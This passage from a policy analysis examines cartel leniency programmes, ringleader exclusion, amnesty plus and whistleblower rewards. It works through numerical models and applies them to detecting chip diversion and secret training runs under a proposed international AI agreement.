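| Both firms stay silent | 45 | 45 |
| It files first | 70 | 30 |
| It files second | 110 | 150 |

Mutual recognition also makes filing second much worse. The second firm loses 120 more than the first with recognition, but only 40 more with separate queues, because it may still win immunity from another authority. If both file at the same time, each expects to lose 90 under either system. With separate queues, a firm therefore files only if it thinks its partner is more than about 56% likely to file, but with recognition it does better to file whatever its partner does.

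These results depend on the numbers. If A thought it had only a 10% chance of losing each of the other two places, it would expect to lose 38 and would file even with separate queues. If the detection risk were 10%, each firm would expect to lose 15 by staying silent, so neither would confess even with recognition.

The lawyer John Taladay proposed a similar system in 2012. As the OECD describes it, a firm would request a marker from one participating authority, or from a designated clearing house, which would immediately notify the others. They would then refuse first place to any other applicant. The firm would still have to meet each authority's own conditions for immunity. Participation would be voluntary for firms and authorities.

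Participating authorities would have to agree on what a request must contain and how long a marker lasts. The OECD thought most could do this without new legislation. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, since a leak from one authority could ruin the searches planned by all the others. Applying to authorities one by one already carries a similar risk, but authorities might reasonably want to start with a small group that trust each other. The OECD found too little evidence to say whether separate queues alone stop firms from confessing. But it noted that cartels do so much damage that exposing one extra cartel in a hundred might justify the effort.

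In the chip-diversion case, the supplier, assembler, broker and operator could be in four different countries, so a proposed AI agreement would need a single queue for leniency applications from the start. The international body that maintained the chip register would be the natural choice to run the queue, because its staff could quickly check reports against their records, though it might not be able to bind national prosecutors. In a placeholder report, the applicant would need to give its name, the signs of diversion it had found, the other participants and countries it knew of, the type and approximate number of chips, their last declared location, and any applications it had made elsewhere. Serial numbers, even for part of the shipment, would help the staff tell one diversion from another, as product descriptions do in a cartel case. A 30-day marker would be too slow on its own, because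 the 1,000 hidden chips could finish a forbidden training run in under twelve days. An applicant that knew where the chips were should have to give the address in its first report, but could supply the contracts and payment records later.

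## Ringleaders, repeat offenders and confessions of further offences

The first firm to apply still has to qualify for immunity. Authorities reject some applicants because of what they did in the cartel, and they reward others for revealing a second cartel. Both policies affect how much conspirators can trust each other.

### Who qualifies in the United States and the EU

A firm that confesses before the Antitrust Division has heard of the cartel applies for what the Division calls Type A leniency. One that comes later applies for Type B, which is open only to the first firm to qualify and only while the Division lacks the evidence to convict it. Besides confessing fully, cooperating and trying to repay its victims, an applicant for either kind must meet further conditions in the Justice Department's manual. It must:

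- report promptly once it discovers the offence;
- confess as a company, instead of leaving it to individual executives;
- do its best to repair the harm and improve its compliance programme;
- not have coerced anyone into taking part, and not clearly have been the cartel's leader or originator.

For Type B, prosecutors also decide whether leniency would be unfair to others, considering the applicant's role, its criminal record and when it applied. A firm that reports a cartel but doesn't meet the conditions can't get a declination (a decision not to prosecute).

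The promptness condition discourages firms from waiting to confess, because a firm that waits now risks losing leniency. The Department of Justice's 1993 *Corporate Leniency Policy*, since rescinded, required a firm to leave a cartel promptly but not to report it promptly. A firm could leave quietly, keep its evidence and confess only if an investigation seemed likely. But the condition also gives a firm that has already waited too long less reason to confess at all.

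American rules have also become stricter towards ringleaders. Under the 1993 policy, a firm that had led its cartel failed the ordinary conditions but could still apply under an alternative set, where its role was only one consideration and counted for less if it came forward early. The current manual excludes a clear leader from both Type A and Type B, but the exclusion covers only "the leader". *Cartel Ringleaders and the Corporate Leniency Program* (Bos and Wandschneider, 2011) quotes guidance from 1998 in which the Division said that if a cartel had two or more leaders, or its members were equals, any of them could qualify.

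The European Commission, by contrast, has narrowed its exclusion. Its 1996 notice denied the largest reductions to any firm that had instigated the cartel or played a "determining role" in it. Since 2002 it has excluded only firms that coerced others from immunity, and even they can get a reduced fine. Canada dropped its exclusion of instigators in 2010.

### The case for and against excluding ringleaders

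Excluding ringleaders from immunity appeals to a sense of fairness, because a firm that recruits its competitors and runs their cartel for ten years seems to deserve immunity least. Exclusion may also stop some cartels from forming. If the organiser cannot get immunity, each firm has a reason to leave the organising to another, and perhaps no firm will do it.

On the other hand, the organiser usually has the best evidence, because it arranged the meetings and kept the records. Excluding it from leniency also assures the other members that it can't escape punishment by reporting them. In the two-party reporting game with F = 100, L = 30, no retaliation and a 10% risk of detection, each party does better to confess if it thinks the other is more than about 25% likely to confess. If one party is an excluded ringleader, it would receive the full punishment if it confessed, so it keeps quiet.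 Its partner therefore doesn't expect to be reported, and also keeps quiet unless the risk of detection exceeds 23%.

In a larger conspiracy, the ordinary members can still race each other to confess. If one of four members is excluded, the other three compete for immunity, and joining the race is worthwhile as long as R is below 33, compared with 25 when all four compete. Exclusion therefore does the most damage in a conspiracy of two, and many violations of an AI agreement might have only two knowing participants.

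Bos and Wandschneider examined 75 Commission decisions from 2000 to 2010 and found 14 in which the Commission had raised a firm's fine for leading the cartel, by 42% on average. The true number of cartels with ringleaders is probably higher, since the Commission would name a leader only if it could defend the finding in court. Ten of the 14 cartels had more than one ringleader, so under the American guidance on co-leaders, leadership alone would have excluded a firm from leniency in only about four.

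Leaders usually did useful work for the cartel, and the Commission had enough evidence of coercion in only three cases. In ten cases leaders were the first to carry out an agreement or announce a new price, and in nine they organised the communication between members. Siemens gave the other members of one cartel encrypted mobile phones. Firms that do such jobs would make excellent witnesses, but in five cases the Commission refused a ringleader's request for immunity or a large reduction under the 1996 notice because of the firm's role.

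### What the models and experiments found

Bos and Wandschneider also modelled how high a price a cartel of three or more firms can sustain. Excluding the ringleader from leniency raises the fine it expects to pay, but lowers the fines the others expect because they have one fewer competitor for immunity. The sustainable price depends on whichever member is closest to cheating. If that member is not the ringleader, and the ringleader gains enough from the cartel to bear the extra risk, exclusion lets the cartel charge more.

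Excluding the ringleader from immunity can raise the cartel's price only if the cartel couldn't already sustain the monopoly price, fines aren't proportional to firm size, and the members differ enough in size. Suppose three firms have equal chances of immunity when all can apply. Exclusion makes the ringleader expect to pay its whole fine instead of two-thirds of it. In Bos and Wandschneider's formula, the price then rises only if the ringleader's fine per unit of capacity is less than two-thirds of the fine per unit for the member closest to cheating. If fines are proportional to size, both firms' fines per unit are equal, so exclusion can't raise the price.

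The result is fairly favourable to exclusion, but the model leaves out distrust. It assumes that the authority can't convict a firm that has cheated on its partners, so leniency never tempts anyone to cheat. It only reduces the fines that colluding firms expect.

Chen, Ghosh and Ross (2015), in *Denying Leniency to Cartel Instigators*, include distrust. In their model, one of two firms proposes a cartel and the other accepts. The authority may then open an investigation, and either firm may confess. An excluded instigator gains nothing by confessing, so its partner no longer has to worry that it will. The effect depends on the size of the fine:

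- **High fines.** Exclusion reduces collusion, because proposing a cartel becomes too risky.
- **Low fines.** Neither firm would confess anyway, so exclusion doesn't help cartels and may deter a few.
- **Fines in between.** Exclusion can make a cartel possible that the firms would otherwise have rejected for fear of each other's confessions. In other cases they would have colluded anyway, but exclusion stops them from confessing when an investigation opens.

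Chen and colleagues also consider firms that differ. If the instigator is the firm most likely to betray its partner, excluding it from leniency makes its promise of loyalty more credible and the cartel more stable. Their model has only two firms, so excluding one ends the race to report. They acknowledge that a larger cartel might behave differently.

Laboratory experiments mostly count against excluding ringleaders from leniency. In *Do discriminatory leniency policies fight hard‐core cartels?* (Clemens and Rau, 2019), participants counted as leaders if they opened communication with competitors to start a cartel. The rate of cartel formation was 63% when every firm could get leniency, 80% when the rules excluded up to two leaders, and 86% when they excluded any number of leaders. Participants rarely reported each other, so exclusion seems to have raised the rate mainly by building trust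 at the start. In their messages, some participants treated volunteering to lead as a pledge not to report.

Hesch's experiment, *The Effects of Ringleader Discrimination on Cartel Stability and Deterrence*, found that the effect of excluding ringleaders from leniency depends on how likely the authority is to detect a cartel by itself. When detection was unlikely, exclusion helped cartels to form, made them more stable and led to significantly higher prices. When detection was likely, the results were similar to those when everyone could apply. Jesko Herre and Alexander Rasch had reached a similar conclusion in a 2009 model, which Bos and Wandschneider summarise. An authority may need the ringleader's evidence if it has little chance of a conviction, but can do without it if the chance is good. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2012 experiment by Bigoni and her co-authors found that excluding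 ringleaders weakened deterrence and raised prices.

This evidence favours the European rule, especially where detection is weak, but none of it comes from comparing real cartels before and after a rule change. The EU's change isn't a clean test, because the Commission also made full immunity automatic in 2002. The experiments also can't capture the moral objection. Voters might tolerate leniency for a minor participant but lose confidence in a programme that freed the organiser.

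### Amnesty plus and penalty plus

A firm that joins one cartel may well belong to others. Bos and Wandschneider list Archer Daniels Midland, an American food processor, as a ringleader in the amino acid and citric acid cartels. They list the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche as a ringleader in the citric acid and vitamins cartels.

Amnesty plus is for a firm that is too late for leniency in one case but belongs to a second cartel that the authority hasn't found. If the firm confesses to the second cartel, it gets leniency there and a reduced penalty in the first case. Under penalty plus, if the firm keeps quiet and prosecutors later find the second cartel, they ask for a heavier penalty than usual.

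Suppose prosecutors have caught a firm in cartel A and will fine it 100. The firm also belongs to cartel B, where its fine would be 80 and its remaining loss 20. B has a 10% chance of being discovered without a confession. Amnesty plus would take 25 off the fine for A, and penalty plus would raise the fine for B from 80 to 120. The table shows what the firm expects to lose beyond the 100 for A.

| Policy | Stay silent about B | Confess to B |
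|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 20 |
| Penalty plus only | 14 | 20 |
| Amnesty plus only | 10 | −5 |
| Both | 14 | −5 |

With neither policy, the firm keeps quiet about B, because it would confess only if the risk of detection were above 20%. Penalty plus alone lowers that threshold to 14%, but the firm still keeps quiet, because the heavier fine matters only if prosecutors find B. Amnesty plus makes confession profitable even at low risk, because the firm gets the discount immediately. If an authority investigated the firm's other products after catching it in A, the risk would rise and penalty plus would be more useful.

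One well-known chain of cases ran from animal feed to vitamins. In October 1996 Archer Daniels Midland pleaded guilty to fixing the prices of lysine, an amino acid used in feed, and citric acid, and agreed to pay $100 million. Hoffmann-La Roche admitted its part in the citric acid cartel in 1997. It was also helping to run a much larger cartel in vitamins, and when American investigators asked about vitamins that year, one of its executives, Kuno Sommer, lied. In May 1999 the Justice Department announced that Roche would plead guilty and pay $500 million for the vitamins cartel, and that Sommer had agreed to go to prison. Rhône-Poulenc, another vitamin maker, had cooperated and received leniency. Roche could have tried to confess to the vitamins cartel in 1997 instead. Its leading role might not have ruled it out for leniency, since the European Commission later named BASF as a second leader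 and the American rule allowed leniency for co-leaders.

### How linking two cartels can protect them

Yassine Lefouili and Catherine Roux concluded from a 2012 model of firms active in several markets that amnesty plus may either discourage or encourage cartels. It can encourage them because a firm deciding whether to join a cartel knows it could claim a discount after a conviction, which weakens deterrence.

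A link between markets can also discourage the first confession. Suppose that firms X and Y collude in two markets, with F = 100 and L = 30 in the first and F = 80 and L = 20 in the second. Nobody will discover the second cartel unless X or Y reports it. Without amnesty plus, X reports the first cartel if the risk of its detection is above 23%. With amnesty plus and a discount of 25, reporting only the first cartel would give Y a reason to confess to the second, and X would then lose another 100. X can avoid this only by reporting both cartels at once, which costs it 50. If X stays silent and the authority finds the first cartel, both firms will race to report the second, and X expects to lose 177.5 across the two markets. X therefore reports only if the risk that the authority detects the first cartel is above 28%.

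Robert Marshall, Leslie Marx and Claudio Mezzetti (2015) modelled firms that collude in several products. They found that linking leniency across products can make a conviction more likely in the first product the authority investigates but less likely in later ones. Firms might then form "sacrificial cartels" in minor products and confess to them to protect their cartels in more valuable ones. The authority can reduce this problem by routinely investigating the other products of firms it has caught, but doing so also makes a conviction in the first product less likely.

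The Antitrust Division says that the discount depends on the strength of the firm's evidence, the importance of the second cartel and the chance that investigators would have found it anyway. This partly addresses the problem of sacrificial cartels, because a trivial cartel should earn only a trivial discount, as long as prosecutors can tell how big the cartel was.

### Declinations outside antitrust, and export controls

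For most other corporate crimes, American prosecutors don't limit full relief to the first firm. On 10 March 2026 the Justice Department issued a single policy for corporate self-disclosure in all criminal matters except antitrust, as Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, the department guarantees not to prosecute a company that fully discloses the misconduct, fully cooperates and promptly puts things right, if there are no aggravating factors. A company that falls short of these conditions in a "near miss" still gets a smaller penalty, though the new policy made that discount less generous.

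If every confessor could get a declination, conspirators would have no reason to race to confess. Take two exporters with F = 100, L = 30, no retaliation and a 10% risk of detection. A firm that reports first loses 30. A firm that waits expects to lose 13 if its partner stays silent, and if its partner reports, it can report too and lose the same 30, so it does no worse by waiting. Under first-reporter immunity, it would lose 130 if its partner reported first.

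In practice, the second firm may not qualify. Cleary Gottlieb finds the new policy largely consistent with the previous policy of the Department's Criminal Division, as revised in May 2025. Under that policy, a disclosure counted as voluntary only if the Division didn't already know of the misconduct. If prosecutors still apply this test, a firm whose partner has just named it would probably be a near miss at best. Firms would then have some reason to hurry, but less than in a cartel, because the second to report could still hope for a substantial discount.

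The broader policy is better suited to offences that a company commits alone, where there is no partner that could report first. An AI agreement would have to deal with both solo and joint violations. Governments could promise a declination to a sole violator that reported itself before anyone detected the violation, and keep first-reporter immunity for joint violations.

The DOJ's department-wide policy and its antitrust leniency policy also treat repeat offenders differently. AGG's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* reports that the new policy broadens how prosecutors consider a company's earlier offences, so a previously convicted firm could lose its guarantee. In antitrust, Type A leniency doesn't require a clean record, and amnesty plus is meant for firms that prosecutors are already punishing. The antitrust approach seems better at finding further offences,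 but it is harder to defend as just.

The new policy covers export-control offences. Antitrust is its only exception, and it replaces the policies of the Department's individual components, The Washington Times (2026) reports. Under its old policy, the National Security Division, which prosecutes illegal exports, normally offered a non-prosecution agreement to a company that reported itself. This is less generous than a declination because the company has to accept terms. A server assembler that helped to smuggle chips could therefore now hope for a declination, whether or not its partners had confessed to something else.

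But the National Security Division's old policy treated the knowing involvement of senior managers, and exports of especially sensitive items, as aggravating factors. If prosecutors take the same view under the new policy, a company whose directors had joined a scheme to smuggle advanced chips would have no guarantee of a declination. Even if the Justice Department declines to prosecute, the Commerce Department can impose civil penalties for the same exports or bar the company from exporting. Exporters often report to the Commerce Department first, and Mondaq notes that some disclosures to other agencies may now earn credit with prosecutors.

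Companies have reported their own illegal exports before. In May 2024 the Justice Department declined to prosecute MilliporeSigma, a biochemical supplier that had reported a scheme in which one of its salespeople helped divert products to China. The company was more a deceived supplier than a conspirator, so the case is weak evidence that a firm that had planned the smuggling would come forward.

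### The developer and a second site in the shared-training case

In the shared-training case, a proposed AI agreement should probably not exclude the developer from immunity just for organising the run. The developer holds the code and the finished model, and may be the only party that knows where all the copies are. Excluding it would also assure the cloud provider that the developer had no reason to confess first. The developer might seldom apply for immunity, since it would lose the model anyway, but the provider couldn't be sure of that. Negotiators could still exclude a developer that had coerced the provider, for example by threatening to cancel its largest contract. One disclosed site could also lead to others. If the data-centre host confessed first, the provider would be too late for immunity in that case, but it could still earn a lower penalty by telling inspectors where it had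 hidden another run. The reduction should depend on the size of the second run. Otherwise a violator could set up a cluster of a few dozen chips just to have something to confess if inspectors found its large one.

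## Executives and employees who can report before their firm

The people who decide whether a company confesses may have more to fear than the company does. American law lets them report on their own. An executive who suspects that his board will keep quiet, or will confess too late to protect him, can go to the Antitrust Division without telling anyone at work. The firm therefore has to worry that its own staff will report it, as well as the other members of the cartel.

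### Leniency for one person

The Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy For Individuals*, issued in August 1994, set conditions that have barely changed since. The individual must come forward before an investigation begins and before the Antitrust Division has heard of the offence from anyone else. As under the current rules for firms, the individual must also confess fully, keep cooperating and not have coerced others or been a clear ringleader.

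To qualify for leniency, a firm has to report promptly once it discovers the offence and try to repay its victims, but an individual has to do neither. An executive who has known about a cartel for years may therefore still qualify after his employer has waited too long to qualify. Individuals have no equivalent of Type B leniency, however, so an executive who comes forward too late can only hope that prosecutors will make a separate deal with him.

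Most executives would rather get protection through their firm. Under the current Department of Justice manual, how well that protects them depends on when the firm confesses.

| Who reports, and when | Position of a current executive who cooperates |
|---|---|
| Firm, before the Division has heard of the cartel (Type A) | Automatic protection |
| Firm, later, but first to qualify (Type B) | Protection only if prosecutors choose to give it |
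| Firm, too late for leniency | Protection under the firm's settlement only in extraordinary circumstances |
| Executive alone, before the Division has heard | Protection for him but not for the firm |
| Executive alone, later | Case by case |

Former executives have less protection, because even Type A leniency automatically covers only current staff. So a sales manager who helped run a cartel and then left for another company has a strong reason to go to the authorities himself.

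If an executive gets leniency first, his firm can't have it. King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) quotes the Division's guidance that only one organisation or individual can receive leniency for each conspiracy. If the person who reported was innocent and never needed leniency, the firm may still qualify for Type B leniency, but not Type A, because the Division now knows about the cartel. A leniency handbook chapter, *Requirements of the Individual Leniency Program*, describes the friction between a company and its guilty employees as intentional.

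### Why prison divides an executive from the firm

Shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine, but an executive has to serve a prison sentence personally. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a 2026 speech to antitrust lawyers, Glad said this difference had driven the Division's strategy for decades. The threat of prison is fairly credible. Under the federal sentencing guidelines quoted in the manual, courts should impose some confinement in all but a very few antitrust cases and should not use milder alternatives to avoid it.

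In the reporting game, a firm with F = 100, L = 300 and no retaliation reports only if the risk of detection is above 75%. One of its executives might put prison at 100 on his own scale, the loss of his job and bonus at 20, and the damage to his career from informing at 20. He would then want to report if the risk were above (20 + 20)/(100 + 20), or 33%. At a 50% risk of detection, he wants to report but the firm doesn't.

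Individual leniency doesn't always set an executive against his firm. If he sits on the board, he can try to get the firm to apply for Type A leniency to protect himself, even at the shareholders' expense. He is more likely to apply alone if the other directors outvote him or if he has left the firm. The European Commission can't set executives against their firms this way, because it has no prison sentence to waive.

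### What it costs to keep employees quiet

A reward for employees can make a conspiracy more expensive even if nobody ever collects it. *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels* (Aubert, Rey and Kovacic, 2005; final version 2006) explains how. If an authority offers a bounty, B, to any employee who brings evidence of a cartel, and immunity if she took part, a firm that wants to continue colluding has to make silence worth at least B to each employee who holds the evidence. With n such employees, this costs the firm at least nB. The firm has to pay all n of them even if the authority would pay only the first informant, because any one could be first.

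In the repeated game from earlier, a cartel member gains 10 a year, a cheat gains 17 once, the yearly risk of detection is 10% and the fine is 20. With a discount factor, δ, of 0.8, loyalty is worth 40. A cheat that reports and escapes the fine gets only 17, so leniency for firms doesn't break this cartel. Now suppose there is also a bounty of 0.5, different employees handle the cartel each year, and their evidence is good only for that year. The firm then has to pay a new group every year.

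| Employees who know | Yearly cost of silence | Value of loyalty | Value of cheating without corporate leniency | Value of cheating and reporting under corporate leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 35 | 14 | 17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 17 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 17 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 17 |

With ten insiders, the cartel survives unless firms can get leniency. Without leniency, a firm that cheats on the cartel still has to pay its own staff to hide what it did that year, but if it can report in return for leniency, it has nothing left to hide and keeps that money. Aubert and her co-authors therefore see bounties for staff and leniency for firms as complements, and in this example neither would break the cartel alone.

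Long-serving staff are much cheaper to keep quiet. An employee who expects to stay permanently will accept 0.1 a year, because with δ at 0.8 those payments are worth 0.5 today. Ten such employees cost the firm 1 a year instead of 5, and it would take 47 insiders to break the cartel even with corporate leniency. Without corporate leniency, the bounty would still make the cartel less profitable but no longer less stable.

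A firm would therefore try to keep the same people in the sensitive jobs and tell as few others as possible. Aubert and colleagues expect both reactions, and note that a rigid workforce makes colluding less profitable. They also worry that bounties could deter firms from useful exchanges of information that leave evidence similar to that of collusion. They would bar lawyers and compliance officers from claiming a bounty, because otherwise a firm could hardly ask them for advice.

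Their model uses no data, and it assumes that the authority can protect informants from retaliation. If the authority can't, the bounty is a much weaker incentive. An employee who expects informing to cost her 0.4 in future pay gains only 0.1 from a bounty of 0.5, so the firm can buy her silence for 0.1.

### The American reward programme

The Antitrust Division began offering rewards jointly with the US Postal Service on 8 July 2025. The launch announcement, *Justice Department's Antitrust Division Announces Whistleblower Rewards Program*, describes this as the Division's first reward programme for reports of antitrust crimes. The partnership relies on the Postal Service's existing legal authority to fund rewards, so the offence has to affect the Postal Service, its revenues or its property. Mondaq reports that the harm need not be material and that routine use of the mail in a scheme is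 probably enough.

To qualify for a reward, a person must voluntarily give the Division original information about a cartel or a related crime such as wire fraud, and the case must end in a criminal fine of at least $1 million. The reward is normally at least 15% of the fine and is not supposed to exceed 30%. If several informants qualify, they share that total. A $100 million fine, like StarKist's, would normally lead to a reward of $15 million to $30 million.

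Employees who took part in the cartel can claim a reward unless they coerced others or were clearly the leader or originator. They can also apply for individual leniency. In a King & Spalding article, Ryan Tansey thinks that adding the reward considerably changes individual leniency, because leniency alone gave guilty employees little reason to approach the Division without their employer. Tansey helped to launch the reward programme as a Division official and now advises companies, so he knows it well but has a commercial interest in persuading them that it is urgent.

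Tansey argues that an employee can earn a reward even after the Division has learned of the cartel, as long as her information is new, such as the names of further participants or an explanation of a code. This is a generous reading of the programme's rules, and an informant would be unwise to count on it. She clearly loses her chance if she waits for a grand jury subpoena. She probably also loses it once her employer has a leniency marker, because she may then be obliged to cooperate anyway.

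The 120-day rule protects employees who tell their own firm first. If an employee reports to the compliance department and goes to the Division within 120 days, the Division treats her information as if it had arrived on the date of the internal report. Suppose she tells the compliance department on 1 March, the firm gets a marker on 1 April, and she contacts the Division on 1 June. Her report counts from 1 March, before the marker, which ought to help her claim. It is less clear how prosecutors would reconcile this with her duty to cooperate under the marker.

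On 29 January 2026, the Division announced its first reward, $1 million to an informant who had exposed bid-rigging in online used-car auctions. In November 2020, the auction company EBLOCK had bought a smaller rival whose employees had, since 2015, been exchanging bid information with a competitor and placing fake bids to push up prices. According to Mondaq, EBLOCK learned of this in January 2021 but did not fully stop it until February 2022, and it never reported itself. It agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine in return for a deferred prosecution.

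The programme's ceiling was thirty per cent of that fine, or $984,000, so the $1 million reward slightly exceeded it. Morrison Foerster's *Antitrust Division Awards First $1 Million Whistleblower Payout* notes that the Division did not explain its calculation. The Division also did not identify the informant, though Glad called the person an insider. It isn't clear whether the informant had taken part in the offence. In June 2026 Tansey was still discussing only this reward, and no second reward seems to have been publicly reported by early December.

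### Does the second race help the first?

Officials think rewards strengthen leniency. Glad described "a second race, running in parallel with the first: insider against company", and warned that a firm could lose its chance of leniency while its general counsel was still scheduling the next meeting. Omeed Assefi, another senior official, spoke of a "frenzy" of new reports since the launch, according to Morgan Lewis's *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026).

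The reporting game partly supports them. For a firm with F = 100, L = 30 and a 10% risk of detection, silence costs an expected 13 and a successful confession costs 30. If bounties raise the risk to 40%, silence costs an expected 52, so the firm does better to confess. It also has a new reason to hurry, because its employees probably can't earn rewards once it has a marker.

The objection is that an employee who can earn millions from the Division has little reason to raise the problem at work, so the firm may never get the chance to confess. Mondaq calls the programme another potential impediment to companies seeking the full benefit of leniency. A careful internal inquiry also becomes dangerous, because every employee the lawyers interview learns that they may have information that could earn a reward. If one of them reaches the Division first, the firm could lose 130 instead of 30. Some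 managers may respond by confessing sooner, while others may decide not to investigate.

It is not yet clear whether employee reports push firms to confess or replace their confessions. The description "frenzy" gives no count of reports, and one reward is little evidence of how many good cases they will produce. The number of leniency applications from firms would be better evidence. If applications rose after July 2025, the threat of employee reports would probably be pushing firms to confess. If they fell while employee reports rose, the reports might be replacing confessions. The Division might accept that exchange, but it would lose the help of firms that can search their own files and produce witnesses from several offices.

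EBLOCK's case doesn't fit the objection very well. The company knew of the bid-rigging for more than a year before fully stopping it, so it had ample time to investigate and ask for a marker.

### Staff of AI developers

For an AI agreement, the race to report between a firm and its own employees may matter more than the race between firms. An integrated company that trains a forbidden model on its own chips has no partner that could report it, but its engineers could. They don't own the model and might be much more willing than the company to give it up.

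A secret training run could also have many witnesses. Glad made this point about pricing software, which is visible to executives, the engineers who built it, the data scientists who chose its inputs and the staff who sold it. He added that the software leaves logs. A large training run would leave logs too, and to hide it, someone would have to falsify the record of what the chips were doing.

Suppose that 30 people at the developer in the shared-training case know what the run really is, and that each could earn $5 million by reporting it. The developer would have to pay them $150 million in total to match the rewards for reporting. That cost would stop a run expected to earn $100 million but not one expected to earn $1 billion. To fund a single $5 million reward at the American percentages, the authority would have to collect a fine of $17 million to $33 million.

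The developer couldn't safely pay this as a lump sum, since an engineer could take the money and report anyway. It would have to keep paying for as long as the secret mattered. Company shares that engineers receive over several years would do this almost automatically, because exposure could make the shares worthless. For staff with such shares, L is not small after all, and the authority might need to offer a larger reward than one based on their salaries.

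Whistleblower protections in existing and proposed AI laws mostly address employees who did nothing wrong. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, forbids developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect a wider group, with remedies such as reinstatement and back pay. The EU's AI Act applies the 2019 EU whistleblower directive to reports of infringements. The directive shields people from liability for making a report, but ordinary law still governs their liability for conduct unrelated to the report.

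None of these three measures gives an engineer immunity for her own part in the violation she reports. Like the ban on retaliation in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, they would help her keep her job, but she might still be taken to court. In California she may have little need of immunity, because the Act's penalties fall on the developer, but this also leaves the state with no personal punishment to waive in return for a report. An AI agreement that fined only companies would have the same limitation, and would have to rely on rewards to persuade guilty staff to report.

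### Colleagues who could confirm the report

One engineer's testimony may not be enough to prove a violation. If the registry lists the chips as being used to answer users' questions, investigators will want her colleagues to confirm that the chips were used to train a model, and those colleagues may be as guilty as she is.

*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) explains why protecting the person who reports may achieve little. Its model is purely theoretical and concerns hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, so it is not evidence about AI companies. After someone reports a danger to patients, each colleague can support the report, stay silent or work against it. Supporting it takes effort, invites questions about the colleague's own conduct and could damage their standing if managers reject the report. Colleagues who privately believe the report may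 therefore keep quiet, which makes it easier for managers to dismiss. In this model, better job protection for the original whistleblower produces more reports but does not make managers accept more of them.

Ercole proposes amnesty for colleagues who support a report. In his model, a colleague speaks up only if the danger is serious enough to outweigh the deterrents. If these are 2 units for effort, 5 for self-incrimination and 3 for the pull of staying silent, and each unit of severity brings 10 units of credit for having been right, the danger must have a severity of at least 1. Amnesty removes the 5 units for self-incrimination, which halves the threshold to 0.5.

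He cites cartel leniency as a precedent, but his amnesty covers every supporting colleague, so it creates no race to report first, just as a declination open to every firm creates none. An AI agreement could instead give full immunity and the largest reward to the first person to report, and a reduced penalty to colleagues who confirmed the report within a few days.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether the first person to report should take the only grant of immunity, as in the United States. If an engineer at the developer took it, the cloud provider could no longer get immunity and would have less reason to hand over the true job records. Reserving separate grants for the first individual and the first firm would avoid this, though each firm would have a little less to fear from its own staff. That drawback is probably worth accepting for violations that are hard to prove without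 the provider's records.

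## International cartels exposed by firms that confessed abroad

A cartel's members are often in several countries, and the authority that most wants to catch them may be a foreign one. Firms exposed several of the largest known cartels by confessing to an authority outside their home country. Smugglers of AI chips would also be in several countries, so it matters why those firms confessed.

### Why a firm answers to a foreign authority

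Competition authorities claim jurisdiction over cartels that restrict competition in their territory, even if the members met elsewhere. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 November 2001* (2003), its ruling on the vitamin cartel, explains that EU law covers restrictions of competition in the common market, and that the American authorities act when conduct has a direct and intended effect on US commerce. European executives who agreed on worldwide vitamin prices in a Swiss hotel could therefore break American and EU law at the same meeting. Hoffmann-La Roche, which led the cartel, asked the Commission to deduct its American and Canadian fines from its EU fine. The Commission refused because it was punishing the cartel's effects in Europe, while the Americans had punished its effects in the United States.

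An authority with jurisdiction over a firm can do little unless it can reach something the firm values. Roche had an American subsidiary, and in May 1998 a federal court in Texas served it with a grand jury subpoena. A firm without a subsidiary may still have bank accounts or warehouses in the country, or customers there who owe it money. If it has none of these, it may still want to sell there in future.

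American fines depend largely on a firm's sales in the United States, so firms that rely most on American customers have the most to fear. The U.S. Department of Justice (2002) gives the calculation for Mitsubishi, a Japanese company convicted of helping a cartel in graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use in furnaces. Mitsubishi didn't make electrodes, but it owned half of an American producer and sold electrodes for another cartel member. Prosecutors attributed about $175 million of American sales to it and took 20% of that, roughly $35 million, as the base fine. Mitsubishi had an earlier antitrust conviction, a senior employee had taken part, and the company had refused to cooperate, so the range under the sentencing guidelines was two to four times the base. The court fined it $134 million, or 76% of the sales. In the EU, the maximum fine is 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover, which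 can be large even for a firm that sells little in Europe.

Executives are harder to reach than their companies. Hammond (2000) points out in *Fighting Cartels* that American extradition treaties with France, Germany and Switzerland did not cover antitrust offences at the time of the vitamins case. An executive in one of those countries could avoid an American prison by staying at home, but risked arrest on business trips. In a case about rigged bids for wastewater plants in Egypt, American border officials caught a foreign executive entering the United States, and the executive's cooperation significantly advanced the investigation. The auction house Christie's received leniency after confessing to fixing commissions with Sotheby's, but prosecutors indicted its former chairman, Anthony Tennant, who was British. He chose to stay out of the United States and was still a fugitive in 2002.

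Foreign firms in international cases had nevertheless obtained American leniency at almost the same rate as domestic firms. Hammond takes this as support for his view that heavy fines can be enough.

In the reporting game, a firm has less reason to confess when the authority cannot collect the whole fine. Suppose an authority fines a foreign firm 100, but the firm's local assets and expected future profits in that country are worth only 20. The firm could abandon them and ignore the fine, so its removable sanction, F, is 20. With a remaining loss, L, of 30 and no retaliation, it would confess only if the risk of detection were above 60%, compared with 23% if the authority could collect the whole fine. If the firm's home government could impose retaliation of 20 or more, the firm would not confess however high the risk of detection.

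### Vitamins

The Commission's decision names thirteen companies. Roche and Lonza were Swiss, BASF and Merck were German, Rhône-Poulenc was French, and Solvay Pharmaceuticals was the Dutch subsidiary of a Belgian group. The other seven, including Takeda, Daiichi and Eisai, were Japanese. The thirteen companies ran separate but related cartels in twelve groups of vitamins and similar products, and few belonged to more than three of these cartels.

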